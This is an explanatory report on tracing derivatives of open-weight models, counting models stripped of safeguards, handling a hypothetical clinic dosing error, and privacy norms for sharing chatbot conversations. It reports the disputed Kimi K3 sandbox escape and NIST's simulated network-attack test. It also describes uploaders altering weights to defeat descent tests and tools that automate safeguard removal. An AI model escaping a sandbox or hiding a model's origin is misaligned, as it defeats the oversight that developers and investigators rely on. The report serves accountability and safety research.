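An investigator can also check whether two models are related by comparing their weights, which doesn't require the developer to have prepared anything in advance. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights end up unrelated even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes each one only slightly. A test compares corresponding parts of the two models' weights and calculates how unlikely their similarity would be if the models had no common origin. Casper and colleagues describe tests that take little compute to run on one pair, and a method that reconstructs a family tree from weights alone.

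If the suspect model is available only through someone else's service, the investigator has to compare behaviour instead, by sending the same prompts to both models and looking for similarities that independent training would rarely produce. A developer can make this easier by implanting a fingerprint before release, for example by training the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then try it on the service. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) applies fingerprints to the more routine job of filling in missing information about published models.

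How well descent inference works depends on how the derivative was made. Ordinary fine-tuning is the easiest case, and most research has concentrated on it. Compression should in principle make inference little harder, because rounding a weight changes it only slightly. Merged models are harder, since existing methods are mostly designed to identify a single parent and cannot estimate how much each of several parents contributed. Comparing weights directly does not work for distilled models, which may even have a different internal structure from the original. Comparing behaviour might still work, but in *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2025) withdrew a licence he had drafted to cover distilled models, partly because he knew of no reliable way to verify distillation.

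An uploader who expects a comparison can also try to hide the model's origin by altering the weights so that the model works as before but the test fails. Casper and colleagues say this calls for more robust methods. They give no error rates for the methods they describe, so readers can't tell from their review how much confidence to place in a match.

The number of models is a separate obstacle. Comparing one dangerous model with every repository in Xu and colleagues' collection would take about 2.1 million tests, and comparing every pair would take about 2.3 trillion. Thousands of new models may appear each day.

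### Proof of training

In proof of training, the developer supplies evidence of a model's history, rather than an outsider looking for signs of it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the training data, a short code calculated from the data that would no longer match if anyone changed them. After training, the developer generates a mathematical proof that the stated procedure, run on those data, produced the published weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data. A developer could use one to show that it left out a certain type of harmful data or applied a particular safety method.

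The proof covers one exact set of weights, so it no longer applies once the model is compressed, fine-tuned or merged. Whoever makes the change has to supply a new proof for that step, and the method can't link a distilled model to the original unless its maker chooses to prove the connection. A detection rate would mean little, because the method can't find a derivative whose maker wants to hide it. Since hardly any models come with such a proof, its absence isn't suspicious. The method would be most useful to a buyer, such as a hospital, that accepts only models with a complete chain of proofs.

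This is not yet feasible for large models. Casper and colleagues say the calculations require too much computing power for training runs with trillions of data points and billions of parameters. Current methods also verify only simple properties, such as whether training included specific data, and many safety techniques are hard to express in a form that can be proved. Even if the calculations come to require less computing power, they expect the method to help only in niche applications.

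Developers do not report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the documentation of the ten widely downloaded model families described earlier, or in that of six image and video generators, most of which previous studies had linked to deepfakes. Developers may still use watermarks without disclosing them, because announcing a watermark would tell people what to remove. But a secret watermark helps an outside investigator only if the developer agrees to run the detector.

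### False alarms among two million repositories

Even an accurate test for a model's descendants produces mostly false matches when descendants are rare. Suppose a repository holds 2 million models, 100 of which descend from a model known to be dangerous, and a test detects 95% of true descendants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 95 of the 100 but also flags about 2,000 unrelated models, so only 4.5% of its matches are correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each match, checking them all takes about 350 hours.

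The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 21,000 for half of the matches to be correct. Adding a second test with the same accuracy would do even better, leaving about 90 true matches and two false ones, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They probably won't be. If the dangerous model is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen, thousands of harmless Qwen derivatives will resemble it, and any test that compares weights may confuse them with it. The five descendants that the first test misses also matter disproportionately, because they may include the ones that somebody deliberately disguised.

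Investigators can narrow the search by starting with models whose names or pages advertise the removal of safeguards. A much larger share of the candidates will then be relevant, but the search will miss every model whose uploader doesn't disclose the removal.

### Counting models with safeguards removed

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, takes this approach and provides the most detailed count, covering Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. They had the resulting 17,727 candidates sorted into categories by GPT-5, which rejected about 30% of them. The rest included 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

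10a Labs mentions two earlier studies, which profiled 8,608 and identified 11,000 models of this kind. The totals are not directly comparable, because the three studies searched differently and 10a Labs counts repositories, several of which may hold the same weights, but all three are in the thousands. Uploaders published about 89 originals a month until a program that automates the removal appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

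10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that published original models with their safeguards removed, 61% of which published just one, but three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though 10a Labs says further copies are still in circulation. An investigator who watched those few accounts would learn of many stripped models soon after release. A watermark could help link the copies because it usually survives compression, but it would first have to survive the removal of the safeguards, which Gloaguen and colleagues did not test.

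Neither the number of models nor their download counts show how much people use them. For closer evidence of use, 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that build on stripped models or recommend them. A classification similar to the one GPT-5 did on Hugging Face labelled 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and 75% ambiguous. New applications began to appear faster in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models. At that time Ollama, a program for running models at home, was making them easier to install, which suggests that ease of installation matters more than the number of models on offer. However, published code doesn't prove use. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each.

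The study also leaves out the Chinese repositories ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories, and anything people run on their own servers. No count of this kind can include a model that someone strips at home and never uploads. If repositories removed stripped models more strictly, their makers might stop publishing them openly, and the count could fall while use stayed the same.

### Image add-ons and exposed servers

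Image generators need a somewhat different search, because people often share adapters instead of whole models. A small adapter trained on photographs of one person can make a general image model produce pictures of that person, including sexual ones. Researchers can count such adapters from their titles, tags and sample images. Comparing an adapter with a complete model is not straightforward, because the adapter contains only the extra weights. However, it has to fit the structure of the model it modifies, which narrows down the possible base models. The number of deepfake adapters on a site is useful to the public, but publishing a list of them may name the victims and help others find the adapters.

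Scanning the internet for model servers can reveal some model use that repositories can't. People who run a model on their own server sometimes leave the server open to the internet, by choice or by mistake. A scanner sends a short request to many addresses and records which ones reply the way known model-serving software does. Some of this software also returns a list of installed models, so the scanner can identify them without reading any conversations.

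Such a scan gives a skewed minimum count. It misses every server behind a firewall, which should include those of most well-run companies, as well as laptops that accept no outside connections. An installed model may also be idle. A researcher who sends prompts to a stranger's server is using someone else's machine, and one who opens its stored conversations is reading user data, so neither is relying on public information alone.

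### Tracing and legitimate research

People can have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards. Thinking Machines did it to test its own models, and a security firm may need a model that will discuss malware. Their models can turn up in the same searches as criminals' models, and 10a Labs could not tell from public information what three-quarters of the applications were for.

These people have some reason to fear that tracing will turn into surveillance. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer researchers a legal safe harbour, a promise not to pursue them for good-faith safety testing, and that some obstruct them legally or technically. They also list licence enforcement as a possible use of descent inference, so a developer could use a method designed for safety to find a critic who had broken a licence term. Public information can also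 reveal a lot about individuals. 10a Labs says it did not try to identify anyone, but its report lists account names and describes one account holder by occupation and country.

Much of the work can be done without disclosing who uploaded a model. A study of how fast stripped models spread can publish totals and leave out the accounts. Someone investigating a particular dangerous model needs to know which repositories hold it, but can ask an uploader for an explanation before passing the name to anyone else. This is especially important because most matches may be false alarms involving people who had nothing to do with the dangerous model.

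As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, a developer generally releases one fixed version of an open model, so every copy carries the same text watermark. Detecting it in an anonymous post may reveal which model the author used, but not who the author is. If a developer gave each customer a copy with a different watermark, a post could be traced to a particular customer.

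## Collecting incidents when no single party is in charge

To find out which models have hurt people, someone has to notice the incidents, record them and pass the information on. A family tree of models doesn't include this information. A hypothetical case shows how this process could work for an open-weight model.

Suppose a children's clinic runs an assistant on its own server. A large developer released the original general open-weight model. A volunteer fine-tuned it on medical texts and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, and somebody else compressed that version to fit a smaller machine. The clinic's contractor downloaded the compressed copy and added an adapter trained on the clinic's guidelines.

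A nurse asks the assistant for the dose of an antibiotic for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The guideline is 6 milligrams per kilogram per day, split into three doses, so each dose should be 40 milligrams. The assistant tells the nurse to give 120 milligrams per dose, which is the whole day's amount. The child receives three times the right amount for two days and spends a week in hospital with damaged kidneys.

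### Noticing the error

A pharmacist checking the child's prescriptions notices the mistake. No outsider could have noticed it, because nothing left the server. The clinic's software would probably have missed it too, since a filter for harmful requests isn't designed to block a question about antibiotics.

Even companies with far better monitoring depend on people to report problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The share is probably higher for wrong advice, because software can detect a crashed service more easily than a plausible but wrong answer.

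People are least likely to learn of a mistake when someone corrects it in time. Suppose the assistant had suggested the same wrong dose to two other nurses a month earlier, and they had ignored it because they knew the right one. They would have had little reason to tell anyone, and the clinic would have lost its best chance to prevent the injury. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of such near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so. A clinic that already records medication errors could add a question about whether an AI system gave the advice.

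### Preserving the evidence

The clinic now has to find out what the model did. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording inputs, outputs, the model version and its settings, and a dated history of updates, fine-tuning and changes to safeguards. For the clinic, this means saving the compressed model, the adapter, the nurse's question, the answer and any guideline the software inserted into the prompt. It should also calculate a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so others can later confirm which files it used.

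Because the clinic hosts the model, it can keep the exact version that made the mistake and ask it the same question again, whereas the developer of a closed model may replace it before anyone investigates. The clinic has to ask many times because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the mistake appears in 2% of answers, 50 repeats would miss it 36% of the time. About 150 repeats would reduce that risk to 5%.

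Keeping a record of the conversation is harder to justify than keeping the model. Sidhu and colleagues propose five principles for monitoring. It should continue for as long as the system is in use, and its alerts should catch real problems without overwhelming staff. It should keep enough records to reconstruct an incident, and preserve evidence of how many people the incident affected and how badly. It should also protect privacy by default, by relying on informed consent or anonymisation and processing as little sensitive data as possible. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that this last principle conflicts with the need for records, since an organisation that minimises its data may delete the details that explain an incident.

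In the clinic's case, one of those details is the child's weight. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether the assistant made a mistake, because 120 milligrams would be the right dose for a 60-kilogram patient. The clinic could replace the child's name with a code and keep the weight, but somebody who knows the child's age, illness and date of treatment might still identify them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

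Deleting conversations after a fixed time has a different weakness. If the clinic keeps them for 30 days and a doctor connects the kidney damage to the antibiotic on day 45, the evidence is gone. Sidhu and colleagues leave each organisation to strike its own balance according to the risk, the technology and the law. That is sensible, but it doesn't give the clinic a specific number of days.

The clinic can avoid part of the conflict because it has the model. It can ask the same question about an invented child of the same weight. If the assistant gives the same wrong dose, the clinic can report the invented case and keep the real patient's record private. This works only if someone discovers the mistake while the clinic still has the conversation. It may also fail if the error depends on details that are hard to invent, such as a long and unusual medication history.

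### Finding where the fault began

The clinic's model has three ancestors, and any step between them could have introduced the fault. If the uploaders named the parent models, the clinic can download each version and test it. If they didn't, it may have to compare weights to find the ancestors.

Suppose it asks each version the question 1,000 times. The original model never makes the mistake, the volunteer's medical version makes it 21 times, the compressed copy 24 times and the clinic's own version 26 times. The differences between the last three could easily be due to chance, so the volunteer's medical training most likely introduced the fault. Other clinics that use the medical version are therefore at risk and need a warning, which would not be the case if only the clinic's own version made the mistake.

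This test fails if the volunteer has deleted the medical version. It may also give a misleading answer if two changes cause the fault only together.

Existing report forms could leave out what the test reveals. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that asks for the model's name, version, type and architecture, but not its parent model. The European Commission's template, as they describe it, identifies a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software versions. Those fields suit a hospital scanner better than a model file from Hugging Face. If ten clinics adapted the same medical model and each gave it a different name, their reports might seem to describe unrelated faults. Adding fields for the parent model and the file's hash would make the connection much easier to see.

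### Choosing whom to tell

The clinic could report the fault to the volunteer, the original developer, Hugging Face or a public incident database. The volunteer is best placed to correct it, but may have stopped checking the account years ago.

Developers' own reporting channels vary. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described a way to report problems and eight described a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. For example, Anthropic has an email address for safety issues, Microsoft accepts anonymous reports through a security portal, and Cohere promises protection for legitimate researchers. Meta, which has released some of the best-known open models, did not mention a reporting channel in its framework. A company may have a channel that its framework leaves out. The survey omits Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot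 and Z.ai, whose open models are among the most widely used.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, did score two of those companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30 out of 100 for openness about their practices, compared with about 40 for all 13 companies in the index. Model use and its effects were among the subjects that companies across the index disclosed least about. IBM also releases open models and scored 95, so releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from being open about its practices.

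Even a responsive developer could do little for the clinic. It would test its original model, find that it gives the right dose, and correctly conclude that somebody else introduced the fault.

Hugging Face lets users start a public discussion on a model's page and report a repository to its staff. A public discussion is probably the quickest way to reach people considering downloading the medical model. But the staff would need medical knowledge to judge the complaint, and the clinic might have to reveal that it had injured a child.

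Fear of being sued may keep the clinic from telling anyone. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives this as a main reason companies don't share incidents. He founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and had hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and exchange records. After eight years, this has mostly not happened. Someone suing for damages must show that somebody was harmed, and an honest internal account of an AI failure can supply the evidence. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

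He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would help the clinic's next patient, but the other clinics would learn nothing. The clinic might share more with a body that accepts reports in confidence.

### What incident databases record

The databases differ over near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", so it could include both the injured child and the two nurses who ignored the wrong dose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an incident only if it caused harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The AIAAIC Repository includes potential harm, but only if the event became public, and the nurses' experience never did.

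Collection methods affect which incidents are recorded as much as definitions do. The OECD's monitor finds its cases in news reports, while the other two also accept submissions from the public. All three will probably include a deepfake of a politician, but none will include a dosing error by a model on a private server unless the clinic, the patient's family or a journalist makes it public.

Incidents are also hard to count. If the medical model gives the same wrong dose in 100 clinics, an editor could record one incident or 100, and Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. Recording one incident is better for finding faults to repair, because all 100 injuries have the same cause, but an editor would need to record all 100 to measure harm.

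These problems make it difficult to calculate what share of recorded incidents involves open-weight or fine-tuned models. News reports often name a product without naming the model behind it. If 100 of 1,000 records name an open model, 400 name a closed one and 500 name no model, the share involving open models could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Even an exact figure would not show which kind of model is safer, because reporters cover failures of famous chatbots much more often than failures on private servers, and nobody knows how many conversations each kind of model has had.

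### The Kimi K3 report

Outsiders can sometimes find a problem with an open model before it hurts anyone, because they can download and test it without the developer's permission. In August 2026 the American cybersecurity research company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, a test environment meant to be closed off from the internet. Frontier ran the test itself, using free software from the UK AI Security Institute. According to a Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal (2026), the model did not try to break into other companies' websites. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that this may not reflect restraint, since the answers to the test were freely available online.

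The Institute disputed Frontier's interpretation. A representative told Bloomberg that the Institute had no part in the test, that its tool has no inherent vulnerability, and that the problems came from the way Frontier had configured it. The representative also said Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

Both sides could be partly right, because a model can exploit a gap that a tester left open by mistake. The important question is whether Kimi K3 had to work around a barrier or found a working internet connection. Frontier's logs and settings would help answer it, and another team could repeat the test with the same settings. Without that evidence, the escape remains a disputed claim by one company.

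Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, went further and told Bloomberg that a lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The sandbox escape is weak evidence for this because the sandbox may have been misconfigured. A separate test published by NIST is better evidence. Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network and got through 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

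The event then entered the public record with errors. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor, classes the event as a hazard because nobody reported actual harm, which fits the OECD's definition. But the entry wrongly places the tests in the UK, apparently because the software came from there.

Three days later, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) grouped Moonshot with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. It attributed unauthorised cyber activity to all four, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly did not break into any system. A researcher who counts entries would count the Kimi K3 case twice, and might classify one of the two as an attack.

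*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) also cites the case as evidence that open models can misbehave in the same way as closed ones, but doesn't mention the Institute's objection. MacCarthy's wider point may well be right, but this case is too uncertain to prove it.

### Who has to report by law

New AI laws require some companies to report incidents, but they concentrate on the most serious ones. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the rules in the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models:

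| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| SB 53 | Death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or after loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer, outside a test, that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

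Under the AI Act's definition, the child's kidney damage would probably count as serious harm to health, which would have to be reported within 15 days. If the child had died, the deadline would be 10 days. The two nurses who ignored the wrong dose would have nothing to report, because the definition leaves out near misses.

Who has to report depends on who counts as the provider, which is roughly the party that develops a system and puts it into use under its own name. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider. In this case, the large developer released only a general model, and the volunteer released only a fine-tuned one. The clinic's contractor turned the fine-tuned model into a dosing assistant, so the clinic is the most likely provider, though it might argue that the contractor is responsible. The clinic's small adapter is very unlikely to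 also make the clinic the provider of the underlying general model.

The Act relaxes some duties for open-source releases, but an organisation that puts a high-risk system into use still has its own duties if it builds on an open model. Whether the assistant is high-risk probably depends on whether it counts as a medical device.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If the injury happened in 2026, the clinic would probably not yet have to report it under Article 73.

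The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A Code of Practice sets out how their developers can comply, and the Commission has published a form for reporting serious incidents. Even if the clinic's model descends from one of these, the original developer could reasonably say that the incident did not involve its model, because the tests traced the fault to the volunteer's training.

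SB 53 is easier to apply to the clinic because it puts the duty to report on frontier developers, who train the most advanced models, and the clinic isn't one of them. A wrong dose also doesn't fit any of the law's four categories of incident. One of those categories, unauthorised access to model weights, fits open models poorly in general because their developers let anyone download the weights.

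New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition and takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Neither version would cover the clinic's case.

Laws on medical devices or patient safety may require the clinic to report the injury anyway. Such a report would reach people who understand medicine, but unless somebody asks about the model, it may record only that a nurse gave the wrong dose.

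McGregor argues that governments don't yet have the infrastructure to collect and analyse AI incidents on a large scale. He recommends that they begin with security incidents, because they already know how to handle security flaws and companies resist this less. That may be the most practical place to start, but it would leave out the clinic, where there was no attack. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, is broader. It would define accident, failure and hazard, among other terms, as well as security incident, and create a path to federal reporting.

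### Warning others who run the model

The clinic has no list of the other organisations that use the volunteer's medical model, and Hugging Face's download count doesn't show who they are. The volunteer can put a warning on the model's page, but it will reach only people who go back to it. Someone who downloaded a compressed copy from another account may never have seen the page.

Software security partly solves this problem with the CVE system, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. Organisations can then compare their installed software with the list. A similar list for AI models could contain the hashes of files with known faults. The program that runs a clinic's model could download the list and check the files locally, so the clinic would not have to disclose which model it uses.

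A hash identifies only an exact copy, so the list would need a separate entry for every compressed version. The clinic's adapter wouldn't interfere with the check, because it leaves the compressed file unchanged. But a clinic that had merged the model with another, or trained all its weights, would find no match and might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Publishing a test would reach more of these derivatives. The clinic, or someone acting for it, could release a set of questions about invented children, together with the correct doses. Any organisation could ask its own model these questions without knowing which model it was derived from or revealing anything about the organisation's patients. The test would need instructions on how many times to repeat each question. A model could pass this test and still give the wrong dose of another drug.

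Both kinds of warning need a trusted publisher. An anonymous post claiming that a medical model recommends overdoses for children might be true, mistaken or made up by a competitor. Somebody with medical knowledge would have to repeat the test before other clinics switched off a tool that may be helping them.

### Fixing copies that nobody can recall

The clinic can immediately switch the assistant off or stop it from answering questions about doses. Before turning it back on, the clinic could add an ordinary calculator that works out the maximum dose from the child's weight and blocks anything higher. The calculator would catch this mistake whichever model the assistant used, as long as the nurse entered the right weight.

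Correcting the model itself takes longer because each party depends on the one before. After the volunteer repairs the training data and publishes a new version, the person who compressed the old version has to compress the new one, and then the clinic has to test its adapter again. If the volunteer has disappeared, someone else can publish a correction, but users will have to decide whether to trust a stranger.

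Hosts can do more, since an inference provider can replace the faulty version for all its customers and a repository can stop offering it. MacCarthy relies on this when he argues that a ban on dangerous open models could work. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. He accepts that offshore companies would be harder to regulate, but thinks a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary businesses.

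The argument is stronger for a dosing fault than for deliberate misuse. Clinics do not want to use a model that overdoses children, and most would replace it if they knew. But removing the file from Hugging Face would not alert them to the fault, and it could destroy evidence that other investigators need to trace it. A repository could instead block ordinary downloads, post a warning on the page and keep the file available to investigators.

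Report forms commonly ask when an incident ended. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the end could mean the day someone repaired the system or the day the harm stopped, and their own template uses the day the system returned to normal. The clinic can enter the day it corrected its assistant. The volunteer's model has no such date, because each copy remains dangerous until the person running it replaces it.

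## Contextual integrity: when passing on a conversation breaches privacy

Most ways of finding a fault like the clinic's require someone to pass on what a user wrote or the model answered. A host's staff may read a flagged conversation, a deployer may send one to the developer, and a researcher may count thousands of them. People accept some of these practices and resent others, and secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to tell a specialist about it, but not the patient's employer.

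In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum (2004) built a theory of privacy on expectations of this kind. She was writing about public surveillance, such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards. Older theories handled it badly because the people being watched were already in plain view. She proposed that anyone who gathers or passes on personal information should follow the norms of the setting it came from. Doing so preserves what she calls contextual integrity.

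### Five parameters

Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, describes a context as a structured social setting, such as health care, education or an election. Each context has its own roles, activities, rules and purposes. In health care, for example, doctors examine patients in order to make them well. Some of the rules govern how personal information moves from one party to another, and a complete statement of such a rule has five parameters:

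- The **subject** is the person the information is about.
- The **sender** passes it on.
- The **recipient** gets it.
- The **type of information** might be a diagnosis, an address or a salary.
- The **transmission principle** is the condition under which the information moves.

The sender, recipient and subject each act in a role. A nurse may read a neighbour's test results as the neighbour's nurse, but not out of curiosity.

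Confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on, is one of the best-known transmission principles. Others require the subject's consent, or only that someone tell the subject. Some information is passed on because the recipient needs it, because the law compels the sender to reveal it, or because someone has paid for it. Friends often follow a principle of reciprocity, confiding in each other.

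Changing one parameter can turn an ordinary flow of information into a breach. A doctor who sends a patient's blood test to a specialist in confidence does what the patient expects. If the doctor sells the same result to a drug company, the subject, sender and type of information stay the same, but the recipient and the transmission principle are now wrong.

### Why secrecy and consent are not enough

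Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information shared with one party is "up for grabs" for everybody else. If privacy meant secrecy, someone who typed a question into a hosted chatbot could hardly object to the company selling it, because they had already revealed it. Treating privacy as secrecy also counts too many disclosures as losses of privacy, such as a patient telling an ambulance crew about a heart condition.

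In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that consent rests on the false assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Clearer privacy policies won't solve this. A pupil using a homework tutor built on an open model would have to know about the deployer, perhaps a router, the inference provider and the retention contracts between them. Nissenbaum wants rules for each context that limit what a website may collect, whom it may share the information with and on what conditions.

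Consent is one transmission principle among several in her theory, and it is not always necessary or sufficient. Doctors have to tell public health officials about certain diseases whether or not the patient agrees. If a woman asks a chatbot how to help her alcoholic brother, he is also a subject of the conversation, so she can agree to share her own part of it but can't agree on his behalf.

### One health question, four flows

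Suppose a woman finds a lump in her breast and asks an open-weight model whether it could be cancer. She mentions that her mother had the disease and that she hasn't told her husband about the lump. Her conversation might go to any of four places:

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on her laptop | None | None | The woman and her family | Conversation | None needed |
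| The host's abuse team reads it | The woman | The host's reviewers | The woman and her family | Conversation | Review only if a filter flags it |
| The host sends it to the developer | The host | The developer's staff | The woman and her family | Conversation | The companies' contract |
| The host counts it in a published total | The host | Anyone | A large group of users | A number | Publication of totals only |

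If she runs the model on her own laptop, nobody else receives the information, so there is no flow for a norm to govern. But if she runs it on a laptop her employer owns, and the employer copies its files, the employer becomes a recipient, and she may be worse off than if she had used a hosted service.

In the second flow, she uses the same model through an inference provider. She writes that she couldn't live through what her mother went through, a filter flags the sentence, and an employee reads the conversation. The main change is the recipient, because she expected a machine to process her words and now a person knows about the lump. The provider may have a good reason to read the conversation, since she might be suicidal. A strict rule that reviewers look only at flagged conversations and keep them confidential would limit the intrusion, but she may never have heard of the rule.

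The host then sends the conversation to the model's developer, which wants to know how well the model answers medical questions. The sender and recipient have both changed, but the change in the transmission principle matters most. The user gave the host her words to get an answer, and the reviewers read them to check for danger, but the developer gets them under a contract she had no part in. Deleting her name would change the type of information slightly, but the conversation would still reveal the lump, her mother's cancer and the secret she is keeping from her husband.

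In the last flow, the host publishes the number of conversations about breast lumps that month, say 41,000. The type of information has changed from a conversation to a number, and the recipient is now the public. The public would have been the worst recipient for the conversation itself, but few people would probably mind being one of 41,000. They might mind being one of three, because if the number came from a small company's internal assistant, a colleague who knew she had been to the doctor could guess who had asked.

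Before the host can publish a total, a person or program has to count the conversations. If an employee reads them to do this, the last flow includes another flow much like the second. A program that counts them without showing them to staff avoids adding the employee as a recipient.

### The test for a new practice

Nissenbaum's nine-step test can be applied to the host that sends conversations to the developer. The first four steps describe the practice as a flow of information and identify its context, the parties and the transmission principles. The fifth compares the practice with the norms people already follow. In the sixth, any significant departure from those norms counts as a prima facie violation, a breach unless someone can justify it. Nissenbaum admits that the test is "inherently conservative" up to this point, since it is biased against anything new.

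A new practice can overcome the objection in the next two steps. In the seventh, the person applying the test considers the practice's harms, threats to freedom, and effects on power and fairness. In the eighth, they ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the context. In the ninth, they recommend for or against the practice.

Disease reporting passes this test although it departs from strict confidentiality. In Nissenbaum's account, this is because it supports the values of health care, not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. The developer could make a similar argument. If women get answers from its model that their lumps are harmless, some will delay seeing a doctor, and the developer can't correct the fault without learning about it.

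That argument supports a narrow flow of information. Doctors report only specific diseases, and only to specific officials. The developer needs the question about the lump and the model's answer, and probably the family history because it affects the risk, but it doesn't need to know what the woman has told her husband. The argument also wouldn't cover using the conversation to sell advertisements. An invented patient, like the one in the clinic's test, would be better still, because the conversation wouldn't be about a real person.

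The second step, identifying the context, is hard because asking a model about a lump resembles asking a doctor, looking it up in a library and calling a company's helpline. People who think of a library will object to the abuse team reading the conversation, because librarians don't monitor what people read. People who think of a helpline will expect the company to record it. Doctors may share information for a patient's care, but the host's reviewers aren't caring for the user.

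Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that this vagueness would make the theory harmful if courts adopted it. A company that wants people's data can pay skilled lawyers to find a convenient comparison and argue that its use of the data benefits everyone. It can do this in case after case, while most people who sue it will go to court only once. Diamantis is predicting how judges would behave, and he doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better. He also cites earlier critics, including James Rule, who argues that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, whom he also cites, argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people.

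Despite these objections, the test is useful for monitoring because its five parameters show exactly what a host proposes to change, which privacy policies often obscure. But the host and the developer both gain from access to the conversations, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether a chatbot is more like a doctor or a helpline.

### What 300 ChatGPT users thought appropriate

Users are the obvious people to consult. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT. Each read 30 short scenarios, or vignettes, in which their own ChatGPT conversations had gone to somebody else. The survey software varied seven details at random:

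- who received the conversations, from a hospital or university researcher to an insurance company
- whether the recipient was in the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, such as advertising, fighting terrorism or studying AI's risks to society
- which conversations the recipient got
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent, merely informed the user, or done neither
- whether the conversations were anonymous
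- whether they still contained personally identifying details.

The participants rated how appropriate the use in each vignette was and how much it would concern them, both on a 100-point scale. Across all 9,000 vignettes, appropriateness averaged 37.6 and concern averaged 67.3.

The researchers then estimated how much each detail affected the ratings. Their baseline was a favourable case in which an American hospital receives all of a user's conversations in order to improve people's experience with AI. The user has consented in advance, and the conversations are anonymous and free of identifying details. These are some of the estimated changes from that baseline:

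| Change | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline rating) | 41.4 | 62.4 |
| Nobody informed the user | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| The user was informed but not asked | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Big tech company instead of hospital | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Charitable foundation instead of hospital | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| Studying AI's risks instead of improving the experience | +0.4 | 0.0 |

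Only the safeguards had a detectable effect. Tran and colleagues found no statistically clear effect from who received the conversations, the recipient's country, the purpose of sharing or which conversations were shared. They had expected participants to be more worried about insurers, technology companies and foreign recipients.

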